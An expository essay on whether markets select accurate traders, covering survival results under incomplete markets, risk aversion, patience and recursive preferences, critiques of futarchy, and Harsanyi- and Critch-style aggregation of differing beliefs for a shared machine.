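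Coury and Sciubba proved that if markets stay incomplete and no state's probability gets too close to zero, any trader who survives could have done exactly the same with beliefs that never come to agree with the truth.

Mistakes like these may be harmless, since prices are the same as if the trader were right. Coury and Sciubba therefore also construct a case in which a survivor's mistake affects prices. Suppose Freya and Gil each harvest 60 tonnes of grain in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, have logarithmic utility, and can trade only loans of grain. Gil expects more dry years than Freya does, which makes him keener to save. But if her discount factor is 0.95 and his is 0.874, his greater impatience exactly offsets this. They then value a loan equally, so neither wants to lend or borrow, and both eat their own harvests forever.

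In a complete market, Gil would vanish because he is less accurate and less patient. Here he survives, but if his beliefs were corrected, he would want to borrow from Freya, the interest rate would change, and he might eventually vanish.

This balance depends on the farmers having identical harvests and on Gil's two faults offsetting each other, so the example shows that the outcome is possible, but not that it is typical. Incomplete markets can also eliminate accurate traders. Coury and Sciubba cite a result by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay for two traders and one asset. Under some conditions, either one trader vanishes or both repeatedly come arbitrarily close to consuming nothing, even if both traders have correct beliefs and are equally patient.

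### Luck in a very large crowd

A complete market can also fail to reward accurate traders if its traders hold enough different beliefs. Massari gives the example of an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn before each draw, so their probabilities are always right. Unskilled traders never look, and each has a fixed belief about the chance of red, with one trader for every number between 0 and 1. These fixed beliefs are all wrong because the chance changes with every draw.

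A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that the draws have the same probabilities as a simpler process, in which a number between 0 and 1 is picked at random and each draw is then independently red with that probability. Each unskilled trader is in effect certain that his number was picked. Any given trader has zero chance of being right, but one of them always is, and Massari calls that trader lucky.

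Suppose 70 of the first 100 draws are red. The trader who always believed 0.7 gave this history about 8.8 times the probability that the skilled traders did, because their forecasts started at 0.5 and changed with the urn. With logarithmic utility, his consumption relative to theirs has risen by the same factor. But most unskilled traders have lost nearly everything, and the gains and losses cancel, so the two groups still consume equal totals if they started equal. With less risk aversion, the lucky trader's advantage is larger, and the gains and losses no longer cancel. The table shows the unskilled group's total consumption as a multiple of the skilled group's.

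| Draws, of which 70% are red | Less risk-averse (marginal utility 1/√c) | Logarithmic utility | More risk-averse (marginal utility 1/c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 62 | 1 | 0.15 |

Saving is again the cause. A trader who is sure that the probability of red is 0.7 thinks claims on histories with about 70% red are underpriced, and less risk-averse people respond to a low price by saving more. In a market with finitely many traders, this extra saving can't determine who survives, because nobody's consumption can exceed the fixed total. A trader who is one of infinitely many starts with an infinitesimal share, so his consumption can grow without limit relative to its starting level, and the shape of his utility function can then affect whether he survives.

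Prices become accurate even though the skilled traders vanish. After 10,000 draws, the share of red balls is typically within about half a percentage point of its final value. The lucky trader's fixed belief is then almost right for the next draw, and he and others with nearly the same belief set the price. Massari proved that if a group of traders has correct beliefs and everyone is equally patient, the prices of short-lived contracts converge to accurate ones. The skilled traders can vanish only if there is a continuum of different beliefs, some traders are no more risk-averse than someone with logarithmic utility, and the truth behaves as if it had been drawn at random from a continuum. If the chance of red were always 0.7 and the skilled traders knew it, they would survive.

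A large finite crowd can come close to this result. Suppose an event's probability is drawn at random from 100 possible values. Each of 100 traders insists on a different value, while another 100 traders are Bayesians who know how the value was drawn. If everyone starts with the same consumption and has marginal utility 1/√c, the Bayesians never vanish, but together they end up with only about 1% of total consumption. This illustrates Alchian's point about long records of success, since someone was bound to have the right value but nobody could have known who.

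### Each trader against the whole market

Massari compares each trader with a Bayesian who weighs everyone's beliefs. The comparison works in a complete market with finitely many traders because prices there behave much like that Bayesian's probabilities. Massari proved that the initial price of a tonne of grain to be delivered after a particular history stays within fixed multiples of the sum of all traders' discounted probabilities for that history, whatever their utility functions. Even if traders differ in patience, a trader vanishes if and only if her own discounted probability for the history that occurs becomes negligible relative to that grain's price.

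Comparing traders with one rival at a time can miss how the trader who always copies the current leader falls behind. Suppose two traders give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the copier uses 1/2 when they are level, and the results alternate between heads and tails. The other two each give every pair of results a probability of 2/9. The copier gives the first result 1/2 and the second 1/3, so he gives the pair only 1/6. With logarithmic utility, he loses a quarter of his wealth relative to each of them every two tosses.

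In that sequence, comparing the copier with either rival would reveal the problem. The same comparison fails with random tosses of a fair coin, because the two rivals take turns being far ahead and the copier is repeatedly richer than whichever is behind. Neither rival stays ahead of him permanently, but his share of total wealth still tends to zero.

Adding a third trader can reverse which of two others ends up with more. Suppose a coin is fair, Ann thinks the probability of heads is 0.6, and Ben thinks it is 0.7. They are equally patient, but Ann has logarithmic utility and Ben is much more risk-averse, with marginal utility 1/c⁵, where c is consumption. If they are the only traders, Ann drives Ben out of the market. If someone who knows the coin is fair joins them, both are driven out, but Ann's consumption falls by about 2.0% per toss and Ben's by only 1.7%. Ann is more accurate but makes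 larger bets against the newcomer, so she eventually has much less than Ben.

### Learning from prices

The traders so far have ignored the information in prices. Massari also considers a trader who has no opinion of her own and adopts the probabilities implied by prices. If total resources are constant and everyone has logarithmic utility, her share of those resources stays constant. If everyone is equally patient but more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, and the lead among the other traders keeps changing, she ends up with almost everything, because their disagreements lead them to save less than she does. With less risk aversion than logarithmic utility implies, the others save more than she does and her share shrinks toward zero.

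Some traders fall between these extremes and mix their own view with the market's. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) models a trader who gives weight α to her own view and the remaining weight to the market price. Someone who stakes a fraction α of the Kelly amount effectively bets the same way. Dindo and Massari study equally patient people who also choose how much to save, and find conditions under which prices become more accurate than the best individual view.

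In one example, an event's true probability is 0.5, and two traders with logarithmic utility believe it is 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. If they ignore the price, the first trader ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 0.40. Suppose instead that both use α = 0.2.

| Price | First trader's belief | Second trader's belief | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | Second |
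| 0.4875 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Neither |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 | First |

Whichever trader gets too rich starts to lose money to the other, as with the earlier traders who staked half the Kelly amount. The price keeps moving around 0.4875 and is more accurate on average than either trader's view.

This doesn't happen if the second trader gives his own view a weight of 0.9. At a price of 0.40, he would believe 0.67, which is further from the truth than the first trader's 0.40, so he would vanish. If the first trader ignores the price and the second uses α = 0.2, both survive, but the price is on average only as accurate as the first trader. Their views must also err in opposite directions, because if both were above 0.5, no mixture of them could be more accurate than the better one.

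The more the traders trust the price, the more accurate it becomes in the long run. With α = 0.05 for both, the balancing price is about 0.497, and Dindo and Massari proved that average accuracy approaches that of the truth as α tends to zero, as long as the traders' views lie on both sides of the truth. But the price corrects more slowly. With α = 0.001 and a price near 0.40, the second trader would need about 8,000 rounds to gain one nat on the first. If nobody gave any weight to their own view, nothing would determine the price.

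Outside the logarithmic case, risk aversion also matters when traders learn from the price itself. More risk-averse traders generally produce more accurate prices.

### A laboratory test

These models leave open whether people with wrong beliefs actually save more or less than others. Kendall and Oprea (2018) tested this in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* by having people divide their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In its usual form, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other doors that doesn't hide it. The other closed door has a 2/3 chance of hiding the prize, but many people think the chance is 1/2.

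Someone who believed the probability was 1/2 and bet in proportion to that belief would fall behind an unbiased bettor by about 0.057 nats per round. He could make up for this by keeping about 6% more of his wealth each round, so biased people could survive if they tended to oversave modestly.

Kendall and Oprea found the opposite tendency. Most participants in their main treatment had severely biased beliefs and consumed too much, while the minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the best amount. The biased participants added to their losses from bad bets by saving too little. This is strong evidence for market selection in that setting, but people who make other mistakes may save differently. Someone who is too pessimistic about investment returns, like Gil, might save too much.

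Mistakes also matter less if the people who make them bet less. Enke, Graeber and Oprea, in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, ran experiments with betting markets, auctions and committees. They found that self-selection greatly reduced some errors but left others unchanged or made them worse. Much of the difference depended on whether better performers were also more confident.

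### Three separate claims

The market selection hypothesis combines three claims: that accurate traders survive, that inaccurate traders vanish, and that prices become accurate. Someone who only wants to use the prices needs only the third to be true. The first two concern who will have the money to influence prices later.

| Market | Do accurate traders survive? | Do inaccurate traders vanish? | Do prices become accurate? |
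|---|---|---|---|
| Complete market with finitely many equally patient traders, one of whom knows the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Valley where farmers can trade only loans | Yes | No | Gil's mistake still affects the interest rate |
| Urn with an infinite crowd, less risk-averse than logarithmic | No | Not the lucky ones | Yes |
| Two traders with opposite errors who both rely heavily on the price | There are none | No | Nearly |

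Inaccurate traders can also keep prices wrong even as their share of wealth tends to zero. Massari cites work by Leonid Kogan and others on markets where people consume only at the end. In these markets, inaccurate traders can affect prices forever if they are overconfident about assets that pay in extremely unlikely events.

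## Does selection favour particular utility functions, and are they good ones?

A utility function can be good at growing its holder's wealth, good for the holder by her own standards, or good for other people. Markets select only through wealth, so they may favour a utility function that nobody would recommend for any other reason.

### Betting for growth

When everyone saves at the same rate, Kelly bettors with correct beliefs end up with all the wealth. But Blume and Easley point out that a rational trader with a different utility function may fall behind, and a trader whose bets no rational person would make can drive her out of the market.

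Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening in each round. A Kelly bettor who believes the chance is 0.60 owns almost everything, so the price is 0.60 and his own wealth stays roughly level. Four much poorer traders bet at that price:

| Trader | Belief | Share of wealth staked on the event | Average growth of log wealth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 0.70 | 70% | 0.022 |
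| More risk-averse (marginal utility 1/c²) | 0.70 | 65% | 0.016 |
| Much less risk-averse (marginal utility 1/∛c) | 0.70 | 85% | −0.050 |
| Logarithmic utility, mistaken | 0.66 | 66% | 0.018 |

The least risk-averse trader knows the true chance but bets so heavily that she will probably lose nearly everything to the rich trader, whose belief is wrong. The more risk-averse trader gains on the rich trader, but more slowly than the trader who believes 0.66 does. This disadvantage shrinks as the price becomes more accurate. At a price of 0.70, anyone who believes 0.7 stakes 70% of her wealth on the event, whatever her attitude to risk.

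Market selection acts on how people bet, not on why they bet, as in Friedman's argument about firms. Blume and Easley compare this to natural selection, which acts on an organism's traits and only indirectly on its genes.

### Samuelson's objection

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted as Samuelson 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson conceded that over enough rounds a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows Samuelson's own tastes for risk, but he denied that this was a reason to bet as Kelly bettors do.

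The more risk-averse trader in the table shows why she might not care. Suppose she starts with $100, and her utility from finishing with wealth W is −1/W. If she bets as she prefers at a price of 0.60, she will typically have about $512 after 100 rounds, compared with $867 under Kelly betting. Kelly betting has about a 71% chance of leaving her richer than her own method after 100 rounds, and a 95% chance after 1,000.

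But each round of Kelly betting multiplies her wealth by 0.7/0.6 or by 0.3/0.4, so the average of 1/W is multiplied by

0.7 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.4/0.3) = 1

By her own utility function, Kelly betting is worth exactly as much as not betting, however many rounds she plays. The rare runs of bad luck that nearly ruin a Kelly bettor matter more to her than the many runs that make him rich. Her own method is worth as much to her as a guaranteed $302.

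Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly method by pointing out that it maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach large targets. He also lists drawbacks, including extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks very good. The advantages are good reasons for someone who wants a high median or has a target to reach to use the method, but they give the trader with utility −1/W no reason to adopt it.

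### Patience can beat accuracy

Logarithmic utility loses this advantage when the market is complete, resources are bounded and traders choose how much to save, because the survival index then depends only on a trader's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs.

Suppose an event's true chance is 0.5. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.97. Another believes the chance is 0.58 and has a discount factor of 0.99.

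| | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate trader | −0.0305 | 0 | −0.0305 |
| Mistaken trader | −0.0101 | 0.0130 | −0.0230 |

The mistaken trader has the higher index, so he drives out the accurate one and the price settles at 0.58. If both have logarithmic utility, the accurate trader spends 3% of her wealth each period and he spends 1% of his. His bad bets cost him 1.3% a period relative to her, but his extra saving more than makes up for it. He would win with any belief between about 0.40 and 0.60. But the process is slow. If they start with equal wealth, he is typically only about twice as rich as her after 100 periods.

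Patience does not necessarily make its holder better off. The accurate trader would not say she had lost, because she could have saved more but preferred to consume early. The resulting allocation is Pareto optimal.

The index does not include other people's interests. If two traders are equally accurate and one gives an extra 1% of her wealth to charity every year, the gifts reduce her wealth just as extra spending would, and after 100 years she has about 37% as much as the other. Selection therefore works against early giving, but a trader who plans to give everything away in a century does as well until then as an equally patient trader who merely likes to be rich.

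### Growing economies

If total resources grow without limit, utility functions matter again. Let marginal utility be 1/c^γ, where γ measures risk aversion and equals 1 for logarithmic utility, and let g be the average growth of log resources per period. A calculation by Blume and Easley implies that the trader with the highest value of

log β − D(p‖q) − γg

ends up with almost all the consumption. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that survival depends on the same three traits, accuracy, patience and risk aversion, in an economy whose growth is uncertain.

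Suppose the harvest in Freya and Gil's valley grows by 2% a year, so g is 0.0198, and the farmers can bet on the weather. Freya and Gil are equally patient. Freya knows that the chance of a wet year is 0.7 but has a γ of 3. Gil believes it is 0.6 and has logarithmic utility. His mistake lowers his index by 0.0216, but Freya's greater risk aversion lowers hers by 2 × 0.0198 = 0.0396, so Gil wins. If the harvest grew by only 1% a year, Freya would win, and in a shrinking economy high risk aversion would be an advantage.

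Blume and Easley warn that "risk aversion" is a misleading name here, because the same thing would happen in an economy without risk. A high γ also means an extra tonne is worth much less to someone who already has plenty. Freya expects to be richer later, so she wants to consume more now and saves less than Gil.

Losing doesn't make Freya poor, either. She vanishes in the technical sense, which means that her share of the harvest tends to zero. But her share falls by only about 0.6% a year while the harvest grows by 2%, so she eats about 1.4% more each year, indefinitely.

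### How slow is selection?

Yan concluded that selection is excessively slow, and that slight differences in preferences can let a mistaken investor dominate. A simple calculation shows why. If an investor misjudges the economy's annual growth by e, and growth has a standard deviation of σ, the relative entropy of his belief is ½(e/σ)² per year, or 0.0022 nats for an error of one percentage point and a standard deviation of 15 points. If he has logarithmic utility, it would typically take about 310 years for his wealth to halve relative to that of an equally patient investor who knew the truth. Raising his discount factor from 0.980 to 0.983 would more than offset the error.

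Large errors reduce an investor's relative wealth much faster, because the loss grows with the square of the error. An investor who was wrong by five points would lose half his relative wealth in about 12 years. Markets may therefore remove very inaccurate forecasters within a career but leave mildly biased ones in place for centuries.

### When optimism makes up for caution

Kogan, Ross and colleagues studied a market where nobody consumes until a distant final date, so saving plays no part (*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, 2004 draft of an article published in 2006). Two traders have the same utility function and start with equal holdings of a stock that pays a single dividend on that date. One knows the dividend's average growth rate, and the other always misjudges it.

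With logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader always vanishes. But if both traders are more risk-averse than that, an optimist who overestimates annual growth by less than 2(γ − 1)σ², where σ is now the dividend's volatility, drives out the accurate trader. In one of the paper's illustrations, γ is 5 and σ is 18%, so the optimist wins with any overestimate up to about 26 percentage points.

People with accurate beliefs and a γ of 5 will hold the stock only if its expected return is high. The optimist holds more of it, so he collects more of that return and his bets are closer to a Kelly bettor's. Market selection favours his mistake because the mistake offsets a utility function that is bad for growth.

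If traders consume along the way and share the same constant relative risk aversion (γ), the accurate trader wins again. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) found in *Market Selection* that this result depends on γ staying bounded. In their model, a trader with a constant bias can survive when total resources grow steadily and γ rises without limit as consumption grows, even if it rises slowly.

Suppose Freya and Gil's marginal utility is e^(−c/10), where c is consumption in tonnes, so it falls by the same percentage with every extra tonne. Evidence against Gil then lowers his consumption by a fixed number of tonnes rather than a fixed percentage. If he believes the chance of a wet year is 0.5 when it is 0.7, the gap between them widens by about 0.8 tonnes a year. But if the harvest starts at 100 tonnes and grows by 2% a year, the gap eventually shrinks as a share of the harvest. Gil typically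 still gets 44% of the harvest after a century, when it has passed 700 tonnes, and 49.7% after 300 years.

### Traders who vanish but still move prices

Kogan and colleagues use a one-period market to show that a trader with almost no money can still affect prices. A stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1, and low dividends are unlikely. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the stock costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain.

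Now we add a trader who wants most of the economy's output when the dividend is below 0.01, which has a one in 10,000 chance, and very little otherwise. He needs only about 3% of total wealth to do this, but in those disastrous states he leaves everyone else with 1% of an already tiny output. Claims on those states become extremely valuable, and so does the bond, because it pays in full even then. The stock's price falls from 0.50 to about 0.25 bonds.

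Beliefs can produce the same effect over time. In one of the paper's examples with logarithmic utility, dividends grow by 5% a year, but a pessimist thinks they grow by 0.5%. After 150 years of a 400-year market, he typically has about 0.1% of the wealth, yet the stock's expected return per unit of risk is still around 0.45, compared with 0.15 without him. He has bet almost everything on economic collapse, and prices depend heavily on the value of insurance against collapse.

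Such persistent effects are less likely when people consume throughout. According to *Market Selection*, if resources or γ are bounded and beliefs keep diverging, the less accurate trader eventually loses his influence on the prices of claims that pay out in only one state. Some long-lived assets may still be mispriced. For a futarchy, the danger of mispricing is greatest in contracts on rare catastrophes, where a small amount of money may be enough to distort a price.

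### Separating risk from time

The utility functions so far use one number, γ, for both how much a person dislikes risk and how reluctant she is to let her consumption vary from year to year. Recursive preferences use a separate number for each. The person first converts her uncertain future into the certain amount she considers equally good, using her attitude to risk. She then weighs that amount against consumption today, using her willingness to wait.

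Borovička's *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (2013, published in a journal in 2020) found that, under recursive preferences, an accurate trader and a mistaken one can both survive, or the more mistaken one can take over. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* identifies the key mechanism as the separation of risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption over time.

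In the constant-harvest valley, for example, Freya owns nearly everything, knows that the chance of a wet year is 0.7, and has a discount factor of 0.95, so she saves 95% of her wealth. Gil has the same discount factor, but he believes the chance is 0.5 and has a γ of 5. At Freya's prices, he thinks claims on dry years are underpriced, so he expects a high return.

| Gil's preferences | Share of wealth he saves | Yearly effect of his saving, relative to Freya | Yearly effect of his bets | Total |
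|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with γ = 5 for both risk and time | 93.7% | −1.3% | −0.3% | −1.6% |
| Recursive, equally risk-averse but readier to wait | 95.8% | +0.8% | −0.3% | +0.5% |

In the second row, a 1% higher return makes Gil plan to consume 1.5% more next year relative to this year. He therefore saves more when he expects a good return, while his caution keeps his bets small. Although he is wrong about the return, the extra saving rebuilds his wealth whenever he becomes poor. With ordinary utility, he could be this willing to postpone consumption only if he were also willing to take large risks, and he would then lose more on his bets than he saved. If Freya has the same preferences, she also recovers when she becomes poor, so neither vanishes.

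Borovička found that traders with different beliefs can coexist indefinitely under a broad range of plausible preferences in which people dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption over time. Many economists use such preferences to explain asset prices, so this result weakens the case for market selection more than it would if the preferences were unusual.

People may also depart from expected utility by considering a range of probabilities and judging each plan by the one least favourable to it. Blume and Easley describe Scott Condie's work on such traders. Someone who thinks the chance of a wet year lies anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 will not bet either way at a price of 0.70. If total resources are constant, she can survive alongside accurate traders by not betting, but she has no effect on prices. If total resources vary, the accurate traders earn a return for bearing that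 risk, and she vanishes when the true probability lies strictly inside her range.

### Who improves the welfare measure?

In a futarchy, traders' own utility functions matter less than they do in these markets, because the contracts pay out according to the official welfare measure. A selfish trader still profits from forecasting that measure accurately, but for the same reason she earns nothing by discovering that it is a bad one. If the measure is flawed, selection may improve the forecasts of it and so make the futarchy better at pursuing the wrong goal.

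Suppose a trader realises that a policy will make people lonelier, but the welfare measure leaves out loneliness. In the main markets, she can't profit from knowing this unless loneliness also affects something the measure includes. Hanson's veto market, which forecasts welfare as representatives will define it later, lets her profit only if she expects them to add loneliness by then. That market pays her for predicting what they will vote for, whether or not they are right.

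A later vote can't correct some omissions. Hanson acknowledges that bets don't pay out if the world is destroyed. Suppose a policy had a 1% chance of ending civilisation but would otherwise raise the measure from 0.500 to 0.504. Traders would price it at 0.504, because they could collect only if civilisation survived. Counting extinction as zero gives an expected value of 0.499, so the policy should fail. Prices in the veto market would also leave out this risk.

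A policy can also raise the measure without improving anything. For example, a law could make neighbours pay each other for housework they now do for themselves. If 100 million adults each paid $20 a day, measured GDP would rise by $730 billion a year, although no more housework would get done. Hanson's rule against policies that change how agencies measure welfare might not catch this law, because the agencies would count paid services as before. The veto market could block it only if traders expected representatives to exclude such payments from the measure soon.

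Hanson also argues that people have become better at defining measures of welfare. This is a fair answer to the objection that a useful measure is impossible. But a measure that describes welfare well may still work badly as a target, because making it a target gives people a reason to look for its gaps.

Another objection is that voters cannot separate their values from their beliefs as cleanly as futarchy requires. Suppose a representative wants the measure to include years of schooling because she thinks schooling raises incomes. If the measure already includes incomes, adding schooling counts its benefit twice if she is right and gives it weight for no reason if she is wrong. Under Hanson's division of labour, she should include only what she values for its own sake and let traders work out what leads to it. His GDP+ helps by covering all future years, so she needn't add schooling merely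 to represent income in the distant future. But traders must wait longer for settlement when the measure covers a longer period, and shortening it would force representatives to guess which present conditions lead to good results later.

Many people also care about how a government achieves its goals. Representatives could add privacy to the measure, so that traders would account for the harm done by surveillance. But if they added a large bonus for banning street cameras, the courts could strike it down. Somebody would have to decide whether each addition was a general value or a favoured policy, and the market can't settle that question.

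Finally, some traders have a stake in the policy itself and may bet to distort the price. Hanson argues that such bets attract others who profit by correcting it, but the laboratory evidence is mixed. Market selection may not help either, because bad bets are sure to make a trader poorer only if her wealth depends on her bets alone. Suppose a land tax would cost a landowner $1 million. She expects to lose $50,000 on bets that push down the tax's market price, but this lowers the chance of the tax by ten percentage points, which is worth $100,000 to her, so she comes out $50,000 ahead on average. If she can do this repeatedly, she grows richer by making prices less accurate and has more money to distort later ones.

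## How should a group decide when its members differ in beliefs and values?

In a futarchy, voters set the goal and traders estimate which policies will reach it. Another approach starts from each member's own beliefs and values, and requires only that the group never choose a plan when another would be better for everybody. Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* works out what follows from this requirement, beginning with a theorem about one person.

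### The complete class theorem

Suppose somebody must choose a decision rule without knowing which of finitely many states the world is in. Each rule gives her some payoff in each state. One rule dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. She doesn't need probabilities to see that she should avoid dominated rules. By the complete class theorem, every undominated rule has the highest expected payoff under some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the states.

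The essay's example has two states. Rule A yields 2 in both, rule B yields 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and rule C yields 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither B nor C dominates A, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss yields 5.5 on average in each state, so this mixture dominates A. Under any prior, B or C has an expected payoff of at least 5.5, so A is never the best choice.

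To prove the theorem, plot each rule as a point with one coordinate for its payoff in each state.

1. If she can reach two points, she can reach every point on the line between them by randomising. The reachable points therefore form a convex set, one with no dents or holes.
2. Take an undominated rule at the point v. The points that pay more than v in every state form another convex set, and she can't reach any of them.
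3. A flat surface (a line, if there are two states) can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. This means that there are weights, one for each state, for which the weighted sum of payoffs is at least as high at every point in the second set as at any reachable point.
4. None of these weights can be negative. The second set includes points with unlimited payoffs in any given state, and a negative weight would make their weighted sums fall without limit.
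5. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are probabilities. Points in the second set come as close to v as we like, so no reachable point has a higher weighted sum than v. The rule at v is therefore optimal for this prior.

Conversely, a rule that is optimal for a prior with no zeros is undominated, since any rule that dominated it would have a higher expected payoff. A reader of the essay pointed out that some undominated rules are optimal only for priors that contain zeros. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of her error, and she always says that a coin has no chance of landing heads. No rule dominates hers, because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But her rule is not optimal for any prior that gives heads a positive chance.

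### From states to people

The proof works just as well if the coordinates stand for people instead of states. Let each coordinate be one person's expected utility from a group's choice. An undominated choice is then a Pareto-optimal one, and the weights say how much each person counts. If everyone has the same beliefs, any Pareto-optimal choice maximises

E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …]

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is his or her weight.

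This is a version of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. According to *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), Harsanyi assumed that outcomes have known probabilities and that society and its members maximise expected utility. A mild Pareto condition then makes society's utility function a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The version above assumes nothing about society's preferences, but the group must be able to randomise.

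The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. They could be equal, or one person could have nearly all the weight. They may also just describe a choice the group made in some other way. For example, a group might use Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of everyone's gains from reaching an agreement. The result is Pareto optimal, so some set of weights fits it, even though the group didn't use those weights to choose it.

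### Weights that change with the evidence

Harsanyi's formula fails when people have different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers people who build a machine to act for all of them, such as two nations that might share an AI system instead of racing to build their own. They agree in advance on a plan for what the machine will do after every possible series of observations.

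Each person judges the plan by his or her own beliefs. The geometrical argument still works, so for two people any Pareto-optimal plan maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

where E₁ is an expected value according to the first person's beliefs and E₂ according to the second's. Critch derived from this what the machine must do at each step. If it has taken actions a and made observations o, its next action must maximise

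w₁ × P₁(o | do(a)) × E₁[U₁ | o, a, next action] + w₂ × P₂(o | do(a)) × E₂[U₂ | o, a, next action]

Here P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability the first person initially gave to observing o if the machine took actions a. The machine therefore calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has observed. The formula is recursive because the expected values are calculated assuming the machine will follow the same rule at every later step.

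The proof uses an imaginary person who is unsure which of two worlds she lives in. With probability w₁, the world works as the first member believes and only U₁ matters. With probability w₂, it works as the second member believes and only U₂ matters. Her expected utility from any plan is the weighted sum above, so her best plans are those that maximise it. After each observation, she should update the probabilities of the two worlds and choose the best action given the new probabilities. By Bayes' rule, these are proportional to w₁P₁(o | do(a)) and w₂P₂(o | do(a)), which gives the formula. If the two members have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

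Suppose Hana and Ivo share a gardening robot. Each gets a utility of 30 if it works in their garden all day, 20 if it works there half the day, and 0 if it doesn't work there. The robot will see in the morning whether it is raining. Hana thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 and Ivo thinks it is 0.2, but neither cares about the rain itself. They start with equal weights.

| | Hana's weight | Ivo's weight | What the robot does |
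|---|---|---|---|
| Before the morning | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| If it rains | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 | 0.18 | Works in Hana's garden all day |
| If it is dry | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11 | 0.89 | Works in Ivo's garden all day |

After rain, a full day in Hana's garden has a weighted score of about 24.5, while splitting the day scores 20. Hana and Ivo both have reason to accept this arrangement in advance, because Hana expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it and Ivo expects 0.8 × 30 = 24, while splitting the day whatever the weather would give each of them 20.

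In effect they have made a bet, and the robot settles it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer makes no difference to their other decisions, but it matters to whoever is holding the money. For a similar example about sharing a cake, they proved that a machine with fixed weights always leaves somebody worse off in expectation than a machine that settles the bet. With fixed weights, the robot would normally either split the day or serve the same person whatever the weather.

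In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested a program of this kind on a grid with two goals. The first person wanted it to reach goal A and was certain that its moves would always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal B and thought that moves would fail 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the program set out for goal B but turned towards goal A after eight successes in a row. By then the second person's weight relative to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). When moves could fail, the first move failed, which reduced the first person's weight to zero.

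### Do the members know each other's beliefs?

The theorem assumes that members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they have unshared evidence, they may gain more by combining it than by betting on it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives an example in which even unanimous beliefs are a bad guide. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other ball was also white. If both say 10%, anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

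Members may also lie about their beliefs. The method doesn't always discourage this, although a referee in NIPS's published reviews of Desai and colleagues (2018) thought it would, because it favours people whose models fit the observations. Suppose Ivo reports a 50% chance of rain although he believes 20%. If it rains, Hana's weight is now 0.64 and Ivo's is 0.36, which are close enough for the robot to split the day. If it is dry, the robot still spends all day in Ivo's garden. By his real beliefs, Ivo now expects 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 28 instead of 24, while Hana's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that the theorem leaves open.

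### How this relates to markets and futarchy

The complete-market condition that governed Freya and Gil's harvest is a special case of Critch's result, with a division of grain in place of a general plan. Suppose the machine's only task is to divide each year's harvest. After a history h of t years, it maximises the sum of

αᵢ × βᵢᵗ × Pᵢ(h) × uᵢ(cᵢ)

over everyone, where αᵢ is person i's starting weight. The best division makes αᵢβᵢᵗPᵢ(h)uᵢ′(cᵢ) the same for everyone, just as in the market.

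The results about survival therefore also apply to influence over a machine, so the weight of a persistently worse forecaster tends to zero. But only predictions about what the machine observes affect the weights, so two people can disagree forever about something it never observes without that disagreement reducing either person's weight.

Wealth and weight also get members different things. Grain is divisible, so even a member with little weight gets some of it. But when the robot's best choice is to serve one garden all day, Ivo, with 18% of the weight, gets nothing.

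*Complete Class* half-jokingly calls the result "Critch's Futarchy theorem". In both systems bets affect decisions, but people stake different things.

| | Whose beliefs does the group use? | How much do each person's values count? | What does a bad forecaster lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's weighted sum | The beliefs that everyone shares | A fixed amount | Nothing |
| Hanson's futarchy | The market's | One vote each on the welfare measure | Money |
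| Critch's machine | Each person's own, to judge his or her own utility | An amount that depends on past accuracy | Influence over all later decisions |

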